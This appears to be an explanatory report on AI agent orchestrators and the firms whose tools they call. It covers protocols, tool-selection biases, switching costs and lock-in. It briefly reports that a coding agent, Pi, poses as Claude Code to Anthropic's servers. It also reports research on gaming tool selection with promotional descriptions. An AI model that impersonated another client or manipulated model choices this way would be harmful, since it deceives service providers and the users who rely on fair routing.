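# AI agent orchestrators and the firms that depend on them: lock-in, switching costs and control of the interface

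## What an AI orchestrator is and who depends on it

An AI orchestrator is a general-purpose agent platform that takes a request in ordinary language, infers what the user wants, chooses and calls software tools, checks their output and assembles the result. Examples are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026 according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. Many of the tools belong to other companies. A tool provider (a "complementor" in platform economics) is a firm whose software, data or service an orchestrator can call. The interface is where the user states the request and receives the result. The company behind the orchestrator owns the interface, while the tool provider does some of the work out of the user's sight. This arrangement raises two questions that economists have long asked about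 other platforms: how the two companies divide the money, and how easily either of them or the user can leave.

This report uses an invented firm that sells contract review as its example throughout. A customer sends the firm a supplier agreement, and its software compares each clause with the customer's standard terms, flags the differences and proposes new wording. Customers can use the firm's own website, where they log in, see the firm's name and screens, and pay the firm's invoice. Or they can open an orchestrator, attach the agreement and ask whether it is safe to sign.

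The orchestrator takes several steps to answer that question. It first interprets the request, deciding that the user probably wants a legal check and perhaps a summary. It then selects a tool, which might be the contract-review firm's, a rival's, or none if its own model can do the job. It calls the tool, sending the document in the form the tool expects, and checks the output, for instance whether the review covers the annexes. Then it assembles a reply, perhaps adding a delivery date from the user's email. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, define an agentic orchestrator by almost the same list, and they point out that this work used to be done by a manager inside a firm or by a customer willing to put substantial effort into joining the systems up.

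An orchestrator differs from an app store because it can select an app for the user. A store can rank and promote apps, but the customer reads the listings, picks an app and afterwards opens it directly. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) describes two ways that apps inside ChatGPT reach people. The user calls one by name, or ChatGPT suggests one when it seems useful. Calling an app by name is close to the app-store model, but a user who receives a suggestion may never learn that there were alternatives. Real products mix the two. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026), a hands-on review of OpenAI's September 2026 launches, describes a directory of apps alongside automatic recommendations in conversation.

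A classic search engine also selects firms, but it gives the user a link, and the firm can then show that visitor its own page and prices. An orchestrator calls the firm's service itself and returns the result, so the contract-review firm may do the whole job without the customer seeing its website.

A developer framework, by contrast, is only code for building agents. In September 2026 OpenAI released as open source the framework behind its coding agent Codex, ChatGPT Work and its always-on agents, called Dots, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese-language account. Anyone who downloads the framework gets working code for running agents, but not access to ChatGPT's users. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) draws the economic boundary here, defining an agentic platform by its control over access to users, tasks, computing resources or other agents. Xie's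 term is broader than "orchestrator" as used here, because it would also include a marketplace that only distributes agents.

### What the open protocols standardise

Before an orchestrator can call the contract-review firm's system, the two need a common way to communicate. Without one, engineers have to write custom code for each pair of systems. An open protocol is a public technical standard that replaces this custom code, and two such protocols matter most here.

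The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools. The contract-review firm runs a small program, called an MCP server, and the orchestrator's application connects to it. The official documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the exchange. The application requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema of the inputs it needs, which here might be the document and the governing law. The application combines the tools from all its connected servers into one registry for the language model to use. When the model selects a tool, the application sends the call to the right server and passes the result back to the model. The firm's server can also request information from the user, such as which country's law applies, but the request goes through the orchestrator's application.

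Agent2Agent (A2A) covers a different case, in which one agent hands a whole job to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address, states who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A task is the unit of work and has defined states, such as working, input required, completed or rejected. Messages carry the exchange between the agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produced, such as a marked-up contract. The agent that delegates the job never sees the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan, so the contract-review firm could accept work through A2A without exposing its methods. The protocol is in commercial use. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) lists more than 150 supporting organisations and gives the example of Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia uses A2A to pass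 long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps.

Neither MCP nor A2A determines who gets the work. According to MCP's documentation, the protocol does not dictate how applications use their language models or manage the context that servers provide. The platform therefore decides which servers to connect, which tools to offer the model, and what happens when two contract reviewers offer the same service. In A2A, a routing agent reads the skills on an Agent Card when it decides whether to send work, and Ghumare remarks that the examples listed there are closer to product copy than to documentation. Agents can also find each other through registries, which are searchable catalogues of cards. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, written for a 2025 version of the protocol, treats how agents get listed in a registry as outside the protocol.

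Reputation is another gap, because a second orchestrator that can read the contract-review firm's messages has no reason to credit the ten thousand reviews the firm had completed on the first. Xie makes the more general point that a shared message format does not carry over a valid reputation, the user's permission to move stored memory, or evidence that a new version of an agent is as good as the old one.

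Open protocols let a firm build one MCP server and offer it to several orchestrators, which saves the cost of building a separate integration for each. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that neutral governance also keeps any single vendor from controlling the standard. This is a good argument about the standard, but it does not apply to the routing decisions that each platform makes on top of it. Hydari and Muzaffar conclude that a provider connected through an open protocol still depends on the orchestrator for discovery, calls and access to users.

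### Three kinds of relationship

*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) sorts the commercial terms between an orchestrator and a tool provider into three types, based on the underlying contract.

In the open-protocol form, the provider connects by accepting public specifications and standard developer terms, without negotiating a contract. Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The provider builds and maintains the server. Anthropic supplies the users, the interface, a way for company administrators to switch a tool on for their whole staff, and a dashboard where published providers can track adoption, errors and delays. ChatGPT works similarly, but access is conditional. Developers must follow published guidelines and submit their apps for review, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now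 submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Hydari and Muzaffar consider the open-protocol form dominant among the specialist firms they write about, though they give no count.

A negotiated partnership gives the provider more protection. Hydari and Muzaffar's example is the integration between Anthropic and CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. Thomson Reuters brings an established legal product, and Anthropic brings the general agent and its users. In this type of partnership, the contract can cover support, limits on data use, joint marketing and termination procedures, and the two sides do not share revenue. The orchestrator usually still controls the interface, the routing logic and the ranking rules.

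Under revenue sharing, the platform takes a cut of the revenue. The clearest current examples are the cloud marketplaces of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which charge fees on sales of partners' agents. The marketplaces provide the storefront and handle billing. They are closer to shops than to orchestrators, though, because a business buyer chooses the agent.

Orchestrators have not settled on a business model. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched in 2025, took a small fee from merchants on purchases completed inside ChatGPT. By May 2026, Hydari and Muzaffar report, OpenAI was recommending that most developers send buyers to an external checkout. In September 2026 it opened OpenAI Marketplace with 32 partners, whose software large customers can buy with money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Head of Marketplace*,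 lists designing the marketplace's commercial models among the duties. OpenAI sets the terms for partners in its own marketplace, but it accepts AWS's terms when it sells ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS's marketplace.

### Why agents pull specialist software apart

Firms like the contract reviewer have usually sold their software as a whole package. It connects to the customer's documents, organises the steps of the work, applies the legal rules, produces the output, manages approvals and keeps a record. The economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument about why firms exist explains why customers bought it whole. He argued that using markets has costs, because people have to search for suppliers, agree terms and make sure they get what they paid for. Where that costs more than having a manager direct the work, the activity moves inside a firm.

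Hydari and Muzaffar apply this to a software buyer. Building a system was rarely competitive because specialists spread the cost of expertise and testing over many customers. The buyer could instead buy a specialist's package or assemble parts from several suppliers. Assembly meant finding the right components, making their data formats match (one writes the month first in a date, another the year) and working out which component had failed when the answer was wrong. This usually cost more than the premium the specialist charged for a package that was already assembled.

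If the parts of a package cost *c* and joining them costs the customer *a*, the customer will pay at most *c* + *a* for an equivalent package, so a specialist firm can charge at most *a* for joining them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the parts of a contract review cost $40 and that joining them would cost the customer $60 in staff time. The firm can then charge up to $100. If an orchestrator joins the parts for $5, the ceiling drops to $45, even though the firm's reviews are as good as before, because the customer can now avoid the assembly work without hiring the firm.

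Founders and investors have concluded that specialist firms should go "headless", which means giving up their own interfaces and offering their expertise as a service for agents to call. This appeals to specialists because an orchestrator brings them more users than they could find alone and saves them the expense of building an interface.

But joining costs do not fall evenly. *The Headless Firm* (2026), which also starts from Coase, predicts that large parts of business software will stay effectively integrated where the work depends on accumulated records, governance rules, or a central system that is expensive to replace. Within law, Hydari and Muzaffar class legal research, citation checking and document comparison as separable tasks, but not a filed brief or a legal opinion, which someone has to be able to defend afterwards. The contract-review firm could sell clause comparison by the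 call, but a lawyer's signed opinion that the agreement is safe is much harder to separate from the people and records behind it.

This argument is theoretical. Hydari and Muzaffar do not measure assembly costs before or after agents, and how far those costs fall depends on how well the assembler works. When Shipper tested Dots before their release in September 2026, his agent sorted his messages and warned him that a new flight clashed with a meeting request he had not read. It also dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and got confused about which computer to work on. Shipper was only one reviewer using an early version, and he expected quick fixes, but the time a user spends supervising the agent also counts toward *a*.

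### What it means to depend on an orchestrator

A tool provider depends on an orchestrator when a high share of the provider's business comes through the orchestrator and the provider has a poor outside option. The outside option is what the provider would earn if the two sides failed to agree.

A firm depends on an orchestrator when a large share of its work comes that way and few of those customers would follow the firm if it left. Suppose the contract-review firm gets 70% of its work through one orchestrator. If nine in ten of those customers know the firm by name and would go to its website, it would lose 7% of its business by leaving. If they know only that "the assistant checked the contract", and one in ten would follow, it would lose 63%. A firm that gets 5% of its work this way can lose no more than 5%, however loyal those customers are to the orchestrator. Dependence is hard to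 measure because sales records show the share of work that comes through an orchestrator, but nobody observes how many customers would follow a firm until it leaves.

A provider that leaves a platform loses some of what made it valuable there. Xie gives the example of a contract agent that gains value as its developer tests it on a particular jurisdiction and connects it to systems for documents, identity and approvals. Part of the return on that work depends on things the platform holds, such as the record of past routing, credentials, reputation and relationships with users. Without them, the developer still has its code, its general skill and any customers it can reach on its own. Users and business customers can also become tied to an orchestrator as switching costs build up with use.

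An orchestrator can also depend on the firms that supply its agents. Xie points out that a verified payment agent may turn several agents that only recommend things into a service that completes a purchase. Losing its only such agent would affect many of the orchestrator's tasks. The contract-review firm is in a weaker position. If three competitors have listed similar tools, the orchestrator can send the next agreement to one of them, and the user may not notice.

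## How an orchestrator chooses which tool to call

If four firms have connected contract reviewers to the same orchestrator and a user asks whether a supplier agreement is safe to sign, the orchestrator must choose one of them or none. It first works out which tools it may use for this user. It then searches those for likely candidates and passes their listings to a language model, which picks one or answers by itself. If the orchestrator calls a tool, it then decides whether the reply is good enough. A firm can lose the job at any point before the call, and it can't tell where it lost because it never receives a request.

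### Getting onto the shortlist

Users can reach only the tools that the platform has approved in its app review and their administrator has enabled. A contract-review tool does not have to compete for requests from customers who ask for it by name. If a customer does not name a tool, the orchestrator chooses one.

The catalogue an orchestrator chooses from can be far too long for a model to read. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) analysed records of 367,174 MCP tools from five registries and, after removing duplicates, found 288 for sending email, 169 of which had the same name. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution. Software compares the user's request with the tools' descriptions, retrieves the few closest in meaning, and inserts their names, descriptions and input formats into the model's prompt.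 The contract-review firm could be left out at this stage just because its listing offers "clause deviation analysis" while users ask whether something is safe to sign.

Platforms have a good reason to keep the shortlist short. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which AI assistants buy meals or building work for up to 100 customers from up to 300 businesses. It measures the customers' total gain, which is what their purchases were worth to them minus what they paid. In the restaurant market, when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that their market design caused some of this. Still, if long lists confuse the model, shortening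 them helps the user, and whoever writes the rule for shortening them decides which firms the model can choose from.

OpenAI's stated condition for suggesting an app is that it seem useful, but the contract-review firm cannot learn from this how ChatGPT chooses between two useful tools. MCP has no rule for the choice either. Researchers can answer part of the question by showing a model a fixed list of tools and changing one thing at a time.

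### What tips the model's choice

Blankenstein and colleagues assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation, with 100 requests per group that all five services could handle. They gave every request to each of seven models five times, changing the order so that each service came first in the list once. An unbiased model would pick each service 20% of the time. They measured bias by adding up the gaps between the services' actual shares and 20%, then halving the total. If one service gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, the gaps total 80 percentage points and the measure is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the calls would have to move to make the split even.

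They calculated this separately for the services and for the places in the list. The average of the two ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models relied on list order when no service clearly dominated, but a dominant service's place in the list usually mattered little. Most of the models also favoured the same services, so a firm that one model passes over cannot count on the others to make up the loss.

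Researchers have reproduced the effect of list order more often than any other. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools. It correctly used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Li and colleagues ran a similar test in August and September 2026 on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, each model picked the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials.

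The direction of the position effect is less dependable. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pairs of neutral listings, and the model picked the first only 21% of the time. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, and Wang's result comes from exploratory work done before the main study. A firm that managed to secure first place based on one experiment could end up in the position the model picks less often.

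Shopping experiments show the same variety. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop with eight products on a page and shuffled their positions, prices, ratings and labels over thousands of trials. They used a conditional logit model to separate the effect of position from the effects of the other features. In a plain-text version of the shop, close to what a tool-calling agent reads, the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in first place over an otherwise identical one in last place were about 7.5 to 1 (a coefficient of 2.01). With GPT-4.1 they were 2.9 to 1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place instead.

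Differences between the tools can outweigh all this, even when they have nothing to do with quality. Li and colleagues used the same kind of statistics to compare four parts of a listing: the server's name, the tool's name, the description and the input schema. The schema mattered most, with a median effect of 3.82, or odds of roughly 46 to 1 between two tools in equal positions. The server's name had a median effect of 1.48, or odds of about 4 to 1. When they renamed the recipient field of an email tool so that it seemed to require an ID number, the tool's share of selections fell to between 1% and 10%. An engineer at the contract-review firm could lose the firm most of its calls by reorganising the input schema, even if the software that reviews contracts stayed the same.

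Promotional wording also makes an orchestrator more likely to choose a tool. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 used a tool with an edited description more than ten times as often as an otherwise identical rival. Wang found that praise containing no checkable claim raised a tool's share by 43 or 44 points in two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Praise never got a tool chosen when it covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's choice of that tool from 16% to 51%. If contract review follows that pattern, an orchestrator would not send a French agreement to a praised tool that handles only German law, but it might send a 200-page agreement to one with a 50-page limit.

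The platform can reduce this by controlling what the model reads. Nano's correct choices on numeric limits rose from 49% to 88% when Wang replaced the promotional prose with structured fields that contained no sales text. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest filtering out irrelevant tools and then choosing at random among the rest, which removed much of the bias in their tests. But random choice has a drawback for a good supplier, because if the list had four relevant contract reviewers, each would get a quarter of the requests however careful its reviews were.

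### Familiar names, labels and paid places

A model's choice may also depend on which firm a result comes from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers, using 4,822 requests. They compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list. Ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

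A model's preference for certain sites often outweighs a better offer. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the model selected the worse one 68% of the time at the median. With the sites reversed, it selected the worse one 2% of the time. Relabelling the same content with a favoured site's name made it more likely to be selected, so the name itself accounted for some of the preference. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

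Training is one plausible cause of a model's bias towards particular providers. Blankenstein and colleagues continued the training of a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text saturated with descriptions of a single service, and the model's bias towards that provider grew. A young contract-review firm that few people have written about may therefore start at a disadvantage to an established one, and it cannot edit the training data. It can, however, add missing details to its listing, which Song and colleagues found made models rely less on the source.

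Models choose a product less often when it is labelled as sponsored and more often when the shop endorses it. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, a "sponsored" tag cut the chance of choosing a product from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. The shop's "overall pick" label raised it from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang's exploratory tests found a larger penalty for sponsored tool listings. In four of five models, adding a "sponsored" label to a listing full of sales language reduced its share of selections by 26 to 34 percentage points.

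A seller may still gain from paying, because it is usually buying the position. Allouah and colleagues estimated that moving from the second row to the first was worth about a doubling of the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports much smaller values, at most 3.2% on models that respond to price and 14.0% on GPT-4o mini, though more than 80% on two models that barely respond to price. Its test compared products on price alone, which made a small saving easy to act on and probably explains much of the gap. Contract reviewers differ in many ways and may not show the user a price, which is closer to the conditions in which position was worth a lot.

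Orchestrators could also charge for routing. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses a market in which agents bid for each request. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the request and earns a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. In simulations, this auction often lost much less of the available value than the theoretical worst case. The design is still at the simulation stage, but a contract-review firm in such a market would at least know what a request cost.

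Users who say what they want have more influence than any of these effects suggests. The shoppers in Allouah and colleagues' main experiment had stated no requirements. When the researchers told the models to ignore position, the position effects hardly changed with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. When they added that the user was sensitive to price, the models responded far more strongly to price, and the "overall pick" tag lost its advantage with those two models, although some position effect remained. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with tools. When a request involved copying in another person and only one email tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. A user who asks for tracked changes under German law leaves the orchestrator much less choice of tools than one who asks whether the agreement is safe to sign.

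### The call, the reply and doing without a tool

A job can still go to the wrong company after the model has chosen a tool. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) points out that MCP requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server. If the contract-review firm and a rival both call their tool "review contract", the request can reach the wrong one, because MCP doesn't require an identifier that ties each tool to its provider across servers.

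Some orchestrators may ask several firms for an offer instead of choosing one in advance, which makes the speed of a firm's reply very important. In Magentic Marketplace, where Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, the assistants accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, and third proposals had almost no chance. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for early proposals, but in one of the two markets it still accepted the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The stronger models showed little preference for a place in the search results, so firms gained more from replying first than from being listed first. The 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wang stopped at the choice of tool, before any tool had replied, so they do not show whether newer models are less likely to accept the first proposal.

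The orchestrator is supposed to check what its tools return. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this on 14 models by corrupting the output of a web search, a code runner and a second AI agent. On average, the models adopted the corrupted output more than a third of the time for each tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. In some reasoning traces, a model questioned the output or even stated the right answer. An orchestrator may therefore fail to correct a contract-review tool that misses a clause, and a more careful rival tool gets little credit for catching it.

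An orchestrator can also do the work itself. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models could choose not to call a tool, but trials without a call and failed requests together made up at most 1.3% of trials for any task and model. However, some of those tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, require an outside system, whereas a language model can read a contract unaided. Yang and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers they had given without tools after receiving corrupted tool output, so these models may rely on tools too much. A new model or a new instruction from the platform could change that. Platforms are also adding software of their own, and Shipper describes document, spreadsheet and slide apps built into ChatGPT. Any deliberate preference by a platform for its own software would be separate from the biases measured here.

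### A fall from 40% to 20%

Suppose users ask an orchestrator for 100,000 contract reviews a month, and each request leads to one call to an outside tool. One contract-review firm gets 40% of the calls and charges $2 for each. Then the platform updates its model, and the firm's share falls to 20%, even though its software and price haven't changed. Its calls drop from 40,000 to 20,000 a month, and its monthly sales from $80,000 to $40,000. If each call costs the firm 50 cents to serve and its fixed costs are $50,000 a month, its monthly profit of $10,000 becomes a loss of $20,000.

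The figures are invented, but a fall of this size is realistic. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one during their research, Allouah and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the same products, again shuffling the positions. A Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points and a mouse pad's by about 16, and different products became the best-selling desk lamp and toilet paper. The final version also favoured the top row of the page, which the preview version had slightly disfavoured.

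The firm's difficulty is that several different events would have produced the same 20,000 calls.

| What happened | Requests | Sent to an outside tool | Firm on the shortlist | Firm chosen from the shortlist | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40,000 |
| The new model picks rivals more often | 100,000 | 100% | 80% | 25% | 20,000 |
| The search step leaves the firm out more often | 100,000 | 100% | 40% | 50% | 20,000 |
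| The model does half the reviews itself | 100,000 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20,000 |
| Users ask for half as many reviews | 50,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20,000 |

In the last two rows, the firm still gets 40% of the calls, but the total number of calls is half as large. The firm's own server records only the final column. A dashboard like Anthropic's adds errors and delays, which would show whether the tool had started to fail. Only the platform could provide the number of requests that went to rivals or to no tool.

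The firm can narrow down the possible causes. If calls from other orchestrators and visits to its website hold steady, a general fall in demand is unlikely. If short agreements have stopped arriving but long ones still come in, the model may be handling the easy cases alone. A sudden drop on the day of a release suggests that the update is the cause, although the platform may also have changed its search step or its instructions to the model that day. A model's behavior can also change without a new version number. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row increased significantly between August and September 2025 under the same name, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed stable.

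The firm can also send its own test requests and count how often the orchestrator calls its tool. By the usual statistical standards, about 80 requests before the update and 80 after would be enough to detect a fall from 40% to 20%. The test accounts would lack real customers' histories and installed apps, so their results might not match what customers get. If the developer sells access to the same model, the firm can also give that model a fixed list of contract-review tools, which tests how the model chooses from a shortlist separately from how the shortlist is made. Both tests need results from before the update, and a firm that starts testing only after its sales have fallen may no longer have access to the old model. Google, for example, withdrew the preview version of Gemini once its replacement was out.

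## What keeps users and tool providers from switching

After an update halves the calls it receives, the contract-review firm can look for work through other orchestrators, and its customers can take their agreements to another assistant, but both will face switching costs. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces these to an investment that a customer has made in one seller and would have to repeat with a new one. A lawyer who has spent months correcting an assistant until it drafts in her firm's style has made such an investment. Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $50 more to her over the years she expects to use it, but teaching it the same style would take $80 worth of her time. She would stay with the worse assistant, and economists would call her locked in.

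Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish the cost of learning to use a new product from the transaction cost of changing suppliers. A lawyer who has learned to use both Claude and ChatGPT can switch between them without relearning either, but if she closes her account each time she leaves, she has to reconnect her email and files every time. Companies can also create switching costs by contract, as airlines do with frequent-flyer schemes.

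### A bargain first and a higher price later

Sellers compete hard for customers at the start because they know customers will be difficult to win back later. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical sellers compete for one customer who buys once in each of two periods. Serving her costs a seller *c* per period, and switching sellers between periods costs her *s*.

In the second period, the rival cannot charge less than *c* without losing money, so leaving would cost the customer at least *c* + *s*. Her current seller can keep her by charging just under *c* + *s*, for a profit of almost *s*. Both sellers foresee this profit in the first period, so each is willing to lose up to *s* to win her, and competition pushes the first price down to *c* − *s*.

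Suppose an assistant costs $100 a year to run for one user, and switching to another would take time she values at $60. The seller charges her $40 in the first year and nearly $160 in the second. She pays about $200 in total, the same as if switching were free, because the first-year discount offsets the seller's second-year profit.

This result depends on several assumptions. Neither seller can promise in the first year what it will charge in the second. The sellers are equally good and have the same costs. The customer values each purchase at more than *c* + *s* and buys the same amount whatever the price. Nobody discounts the future. The sellers can also pass all of the later profit on to the customer through a lower first price.

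That last assumption fails easily with AI assistants. If the running cost were $30 instead of $100, the first-year price would have to be minus $30, and a company that paid people to sign up would attract many who never came back. Farrell and Klemperer point out that sellers may spend the expected profit on advertising instead. The customer then pays the higher price later without having had the discount.

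A seller that has many locked-in customers and must charge old and new customers the same price often does best to keep that price high and let smaller rivals win the newcomers, so large sellers tend to shrink. Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices and profits in most such markets. Klemperer found little convincing evidence of this from real markets, though limited laboratory evidence pointed the same way. Some estimates of switching costs are also hard to believe. One that Farrell and Klemperer report put the average cost of changing breakfast cereal at $3.43, more than the price of any brand.

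Sellers can exploit locked-in customers through quality as well as price. An orchestrator could keep its subscription at $20 a month but answer more requests with a cheaper model, which would be harder for users to notice than a price rise.

### What users and firms would have to leave behind

The lawyer's assistant stores her preferences and past conversations. She has given it permission to read her email, calendar and files, and she may have paid for a year in advance. If she also runs background agents, she would have to set each one up again if she switched. OpenAI's always-on agents, Dots, each have their own cloud computer and browser, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

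An assistant account can also become useful in other apps. Parekh describes "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets users use their ChatGPT identity and existing AI allowance in other companies' apps. It launched with 16 partners, including the note-taking app Notion. Someone who uses it in five apps and then leaves ChatGPT may have to set up a new login and pay separately for AI in each one.

Some developers have tried to make subscriptions less of a barrier to switching. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents. One of them, Pi, identifies itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, so that users can draw on their existing Claude subscriptions. This works only while Anthropic fails to detect it or chooses to allow it.

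Switching is harder for companies than for individuals. An administrator may have approved dozens of tools and set rules about which staff can use them. Contracts can also create a switching cost, because a company that has committed to spend a certain amount with OpenAI loses money if it leaves before spending it.

The contract-review firm can add a second orchestrator without leaving the first, so its main concern is what it would have to redo. Its MCP server will mostly carry over, but an interactive panel built for ChatGPT may not. The second platform will also want to do its own review of the tool. The firm may also have spent months rewording its listing to suit one model, and another model may respond differently to the same wording.

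The firm's usage record and credentials stay behind on the first platform. Customers gave permission for their documents to reach the firm through ChatGPT, and they would have to give it again elsewhere. These losses matter most if the firm leaves ChatGPT altogether, but even if it stays and adds a second orchestrator, it starts there with no usage record or customer permissions. The next section discusses how this affects the firm's willingness to invest.

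### How many people use more than one assistant

Most people who use AI apps use only one. In February 2026, about 20% used two or more, according to *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from Apptopia, which tracks app use.

Surveys suggest more overlap, probably because they count occasional use and use on computers. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 66% of respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% used both for this. The minimum is 23% for planning travel and 30% for learning.

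People who try a second assistant rarely give up the first. Apptopia's July brief compared how long people spent in their old app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. Time in the old app rose in every case but one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. The brief had no comparison group of similar people who did not download a rival, so the increases may only mean that people try a second assistant when they are becoming more interested in AI.

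Market shares have still moved quickly. ChatGPT's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps in the US fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from about 13% to 25%, according to Apptopia's March brief. Farrell and Klemperer's models would predict a falling share for the largest seller, but the fall could also have come from new users choosing Gemini because it was already on their phones. New users do not explain all of the fall, because ChatGPT's mobile app had also lost daily users in the US for four months in a row.

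Some users leave over a single event, even though they lose the memory and history they have built up. The American Bazaar, citing research by the app-data company Sensor Tower, reports that ChatGPT uninstalls surged after OpenAI took a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense.

These figures cover consumers, who mostly have no administrator, no spending commitment and few agents running, so they are of little use in judging how easily a law firm could switch. Software development is a better guide, because programmers do long, complicated work with agents and several companies compete to provide those agents.

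Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex includes an importer for work done in Claude Code. The importer looks for saved Claude Code sessions on the user's computer, converts them into Codex's format and offers to translate the settings as well. Another coding agent, OpenCode, reads the folders of instructions that users wrote for Claude Code. Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released as open source in June 2026, runs eleven companies' agents behind one interface and lets users switch agents mid-session. The agents are still not interchangeable, because some functions work only with Claude or only with Codex.

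The source code confirms that these import tools exist, but not how many people use them. Claude Code stores its sessions on the user's disk, so OpenAI can read them without Anthropic's help. But a chat assistant's memory is usually stored on the company's servers, so a rival can import only what that company lets the user export.

### Why competition for users may not help tool providers

Using one platform is called single-homing, and using several is called multi-homing. *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Armstrong, 2006) analyses the case where customers on one side of a platform single-home and businesses on the other side multi-home. Each platform is then the only way for a business to reach that platform's users, however many other platforms the business joins. Armstrong called this a competitive bottleneck.

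Suppose the contract-review firm earns $30,000 a month, before platform fees, from customers who use only orchestrator A, and $20,000 from customers who use only orchestrator B. If A charges $25,000 a month for access, the firm is still $5,000 better off paying. This is true even if B charges nothing, because the firm cannot reach A's customers through B, so B's low fee puts no pressure on A to lower its own.

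The position changes if some of A's customers also use B. If a third of their business would move to B when the firm left A, leaving would cost the firm only $20,000, and it would refuse to pay $25,000 to stay. This depends on whether customers would take this particular job to the other assistant. Someone who uses Gemini to plan holidays but would never show it a contract is, for the firm, a single-homing customer.

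Platforms may pass on to users much of what they earn from businesses, since users are the ones they compete for. Free assistants are consistent with this. But the German competition authority, quoted by Belleflamme and Peitz, warned that such prices may be inefficient even when platforms compete intensively for users.

A platform that controls a bottleneck can charge businesses a lot, but it may have reasons not to. Makers of personal computer operating systems have this power because most owners use one system while many developers write for several. Yet they have generally charged developers little, because a system with few programs is hard to sell. OpenAI may be in a similar position while it builds up its range of apps. Parekh notes that at its September 2026 launches, OpenAI announced no billing or revenue-sharing system comparable to those of the phone app stores.

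### When a platform takes over the tool for using several

Software that makes multi-homing easy can weaken a bottleneck. For example, an independent company might sell the contract-review firm a dashboard that keeps the firm's listing up to date on four orchestrators and compares what it earns from each. The firm could then add a fifth in a few minutes, which would also help a new orchestrator attract tools.

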